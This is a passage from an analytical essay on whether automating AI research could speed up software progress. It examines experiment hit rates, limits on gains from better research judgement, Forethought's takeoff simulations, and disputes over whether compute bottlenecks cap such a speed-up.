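False wins are a bigger problem, because they make a finite supply look endless. If one useless idea in 200 passes by luck, trials 801 to 1,600 produce about four false wins, compared with three real ones under the exponential model. The measured hit rate would level off at 0.5% however few good ideas remained. A laboratory that wants to measure depletion therefore has to retest its late wins especially carefully.

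The gain per trial can also fall almost exactly as $1/n$ when the supply is finite. In Forethought's takeoff simulations, $r$ falls by a constant amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at a ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 with 40 doublings to go, the gain per trial falls as $n^{-1.03}$. This could not be distinguished from $n^{-1}$ in any realistic log, even though a supply that follows $n^{-1}$ never runs out. Forethought acknowledges that returns could worsen much sooner than its rule implies, or hold up until software is close to its limit.

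### The most that better judgement can save

With a fixed stock of chips, labs can run more trials only if each trial takes less compute. AI researchers could also raise the hit rate by choosing ideas better, or find larger improvements.

Choosing ideas better can cut the number of trials per win by at most a factor of $1/h$, where $h$ is the hit rate. A win takes $1/h$ trials on average, and a researcher who always knew which ideas would work would still run one trial to confirm each of them. That limit is 10 at a hit rate of 10%, 33 at 3%, and 125 at the 0.8% of GPT-5.5's run in METR's test. A low hit rate therefore leaves more room for better judgement, though sceptics cite it as a reason to expect slow progress.

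Always picking the right ideas to test speeds up the search but doesn't add to the supply. If the exponential model above is right, a perfect judge would find the remaining 14 wins in 14 trials. Progress could be very fast, but it would stop once software was about 25 times as efficient.

An imperfect judge falls well short of the limit. Suppose that a judge passes a share $t$ of the good ideas and a share $f$ of the bad ones. The hit rate among the ideas that pass is

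$$h' = \frac{ht}{ht + (1-h)f}$$

A judge that passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones raises a 3% hit rate to 11% and a 10% hit rate to 31%. It can't raise any hit rate more than fourfold, because the improvement never exceeds $t/f$. Getting close to the 33-fold limit would require a judge that passes almost no bad ideas.

The measured hit rates also already reflect human judgement about which ideas to try. The speedrun contestant who had one success in about 30 ideas had presumably thought them all worth trying. To raise the hit rate, an AI judge has to choose ideas better than the contestant did, not just better than chance.

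### Predicting a result without running the experiment

The attainable saving depends on whether anyone can tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this by asking language models which of two competing research ideas had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. The paper also describes a prediction system built for the study, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as evidence that AI systems can sometimes beat human experts at predicting which ideas will work.

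A larger study from October 2026, *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used records of over 2,600 experiments, which had taken more than 171,000 hours on H100 chips across nine research settings. It scored language models' predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the experiments in exactly the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to the results. Giving the models knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation by 0.27.

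To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose that the total correlation between predictions and results is 0.27, that both follow bell curves, and that 3% of ideas are wins. A laboratory that tried only the 10% of its ideas with the best predictions would have a hit rate of about 7%. That is 2.4 times the original 3%, whereas a perfect hit rate would be 33 times. The laboratory would also leave about three-quarters of its good ideas untried.

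The study also found that, in a search with a fixed number of experiments, knowledge from the same setting increased the best gain found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. These improvements are useful but far smaller than the several-fold speed-ups that takeoff forecasts depend on.

Across 13 models, adding this knowledge could improve the ranking of ideas more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. If so, a laboratory can use its log of failures to teach AI systems which ideas to skip, as well as to count failures. Companies with complete logs would therefore have an advantage over outsiders.

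Any test of such predictions needs a naive baseline, because most changes do almost nothing. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental judgement, compares models' predictions of experiment scores with two baselines, one that repeats the last score in the run and one that repeats the best score so far. A model that can't beat these baselines saves no experiments, even if its predictions look accurate.

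Judgement may also go out of date. Under the forum essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter argued that research taste comes from contact with recent experiments and loses value as the field moves on. The essay's author replied that AI systems can learn from the experiments run by all their copies. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them and an AI system all 1,000. The commenter pointed out that people in the same laboratory also learn from one another, which narrows the gap.

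### Forethought's takeoff simulations

Forethought's simulations begin when AI can fully automate AI research. Forethought defines this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed from then on. Forethought ran the model many times, drawing values for four parameters at random from the ranges below.

| Parameter | Range (median) | What a hit rate adds |
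|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times (8) | A limit on the part that comes from choosing ideas better |
| Returns to software research, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | Today's value, if the log also gives the number of trials and the size of the gains |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 (11) | Very little |
| Effect of parallel work on the pace of progress | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | Nothing, though a count of duplicate trials would help |

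The last parameter is the number of times that the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles.

From these simulations, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of compressing three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten years into one. The chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months were 41% and 12%. Forethought warns against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

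The initial speed-up accounts for much of the three-year result. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone gives four years of progress in one year, even if nothing accelerates after that. At the median values, $r$ adds little because each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and $r$ drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits. But Forethought thinks that compressing ten years of progress into one requires $r$ to stay favourable and the limits to be more than ten orders of magnitude away.

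A forecaster can use the progress formula to check whether an eightfold speed-up is plausible. If the speed-up came only from choosing better ideas to test, the hit rate would have to rise from 3% to 24%. To achieve this, a judge that kept 80% of the good ideas would have to reject about 92% of the bad ones. With a starting rate of 10%, the hit rate would have to reach 80%. Doubling the number of trials, the hit rate and the size of the wins could produce the same speed-up with a much smaller improvement in each. Forethought expects AI researchers to work on all three by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and coming up with better ideas.

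Forethought based its range for the initial speed-up mostly on other people's guesses. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster overall progress would be, and their typical answer implied software would improve about ten times as fast. When they estimated the sources of speed-up separately, the figure rose to 28. A simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

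The median $r$ of 1.2 also depends more on judgement than on data. Forethought started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to 4, for much the same reasons as Eth and Davidson. It then cut the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger runs, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen before full automation arrived. The last cut currently rests on the assumption that $r$ falls by 0.17 for each tenfold improvement in software. A series of hit rates and gains from one laboratory over several years would test it directly.

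When Forethought allowed for the time it takes to retrain models, its results barely changed. When it instead started the simulation earlier, with AI speeding up research gradually, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rose to 32%. That version also assumed a higher $r$ and more distant limits, which Forethought thinks explain the increase.

All of these results assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of extra compute. In the model, doubling either input alone raises research effort by a fixed proportion, however lopsided the mix becomes, but critics dispute this.

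### Whether compute limits the speed

Sceptics of a software-driven takeoff argue that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. Once AI researchers have made the best possible use of the available chips, adding more of them would achieve nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a precise version of this argument, which Epoch AI had made with a formula that economists use for factories:

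$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is cognitive labour, each relative to today's level. The weight $\alpha$ is a half, and $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative and compute is fixed, unlimited labour raises the pace of progress to at most $\alpha^{1/\rho}$.

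The table shows this ceiling for several values of $\rho$. The last column gives the hit rate at which choosing ideas perfectly would by itself allow the same speed-up.

| $\rho$ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today | Hit rate with the same $1/h$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 50% |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 18% |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3% |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 1% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 0.1% |
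| 0 | No ceiling | |

Epoch AI used an estimate for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of six. With that ceiling and a hit rate of 3%, even unlimited superhuman researchers could capture less than a fifth of the possible saving from choosing trials better, and could gain nothing from cheaper trials or larger wins. That may be true if nobody can predict results without running experiments. But a sceptic who believes both that most trials fail and that the ceiling is low has to explain why better judgement would help so little.

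Forethought gives several reasons to think that $\rho$ is closer to zero in AI research than in factories. The factory estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, but in a takeoff it would change by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And in AI research, better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Forethought concludes that $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would do little to slow the early stages of a takeoff. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone improves effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

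The argument that more efficient software lets laboratories run more experiments has a serious weakness, because they may learn little from small experiments and need runs close in size to their largest ones. If software becomes twice as efficient and laboratories use the gain to train a more capable model, the large experiments grow too, and the number they can run stays the same. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world can run fell, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Improvements whose gains depend on scale support the sceptics, while Muon, whose gains carried over from small runs to very large ones, supports Forethought.

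A commenter on the forum version raised a different objection to a strongly negative $\rho$. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, the scarce one should have held back progress almost completely, but it didn't. Forethought's author found this convincing against the simple formula, but thought it weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

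Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they looked at how far each company shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to salaries. Economists summarise this response with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Values above 1 mean that one input can readily replace the other, and values below 1 mean that a shortage of either holds back research.

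Their estimates of $\sigma$ support both sides, even though they come from the same 27 observations. When they measured compute directly, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would remove the ceiling. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more near-frontier experiments.

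Neither estimate should carry much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of each company's training compute in every year. The second method holds training compute fixed, so it also holds research compute fixed, and its result can reflect only how staff numbers moved with prices. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the 90% share for experiments at OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though the two figures may define training differently.

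If the inputs do hold each other back, a high $r$ would not be enough to produce a takeoff. Whitfill and Wu show that progress would then accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers alone would eventually set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

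Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026. The 22 authors include staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson, so the review is not independent of Forethought's work. They cite central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. Two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them as low as 0.38. If $r$ stayed at the average of these estimates and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half of full automation. They call the evidence on compute mixed.

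Compute matters a great deal to that calculation even without a hard ceiling. Suppose that $\rho$ is zero and that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of costs in Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Better software then speeds up further research only through the remaining third, and an $r$ of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to between 0.4 and 0.6. Progress would speed up when automation arrived and then slow down. Forethought cut its own estimate by only a quarter for the loss of growing compute, arguing that growing compute had not increased the number of near-frontier experiments. The two sides can therefore agree about $\rho$ and past data and still reach opposite conclusions about takeoff.

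### Experiments that could narrow the dispute

Better statistics on four companies are unlikely to settle this, because compute, staff and training runs all grew together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. Laboratories could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

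The survey would show how much each input matters now, but it could not reveal a ceiling on the gains from adding labour. In the formula above, doubling labour raises the pace of progress by 41% if $\rho$ is 0 and by 38% if $\rho$ is −0.4, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Multiplying labour by a hundred makes progress 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second, a difference an experiment could detect. Only AI labour makes a hundredfold increase practical, so the cheaper form of the randomised experiment, which uses AI labour, may also be the better one.

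Speedruns would be an inexpensive place to start. Researchers could give groups of agents the same chips, randomly assign each group 1, 10 or 100 times a baseline amount of thinking, and log every trial. If the extra thinking raised the hit rate, the size of the increase would measure how much judgement is attainable. If it only produced more variants of the same ideas, gains would level off as they did in METR's test. The result would apply to small models, where some contestants already say they run short of ideas before compute. Large laboratories may run short of compute first.

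A separate experiment could test whether small runs can substitute for large ones. Whitfill and Wu use a factor $x$ for how much compute researchers save by extrapolating, so $x$ is 1,000 if they can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the frontier size as from a full-sized one. A laboratory could estimate $x$ by testing the same 50 changes at several sizes and checking how well the small runs predict which changes work in large ones. A constant $x$ would not affect whether a takeoff can sustain itself, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat the test with successive generations of AI researchers, to see whether newer systems can learn as much from ever smaller runs.
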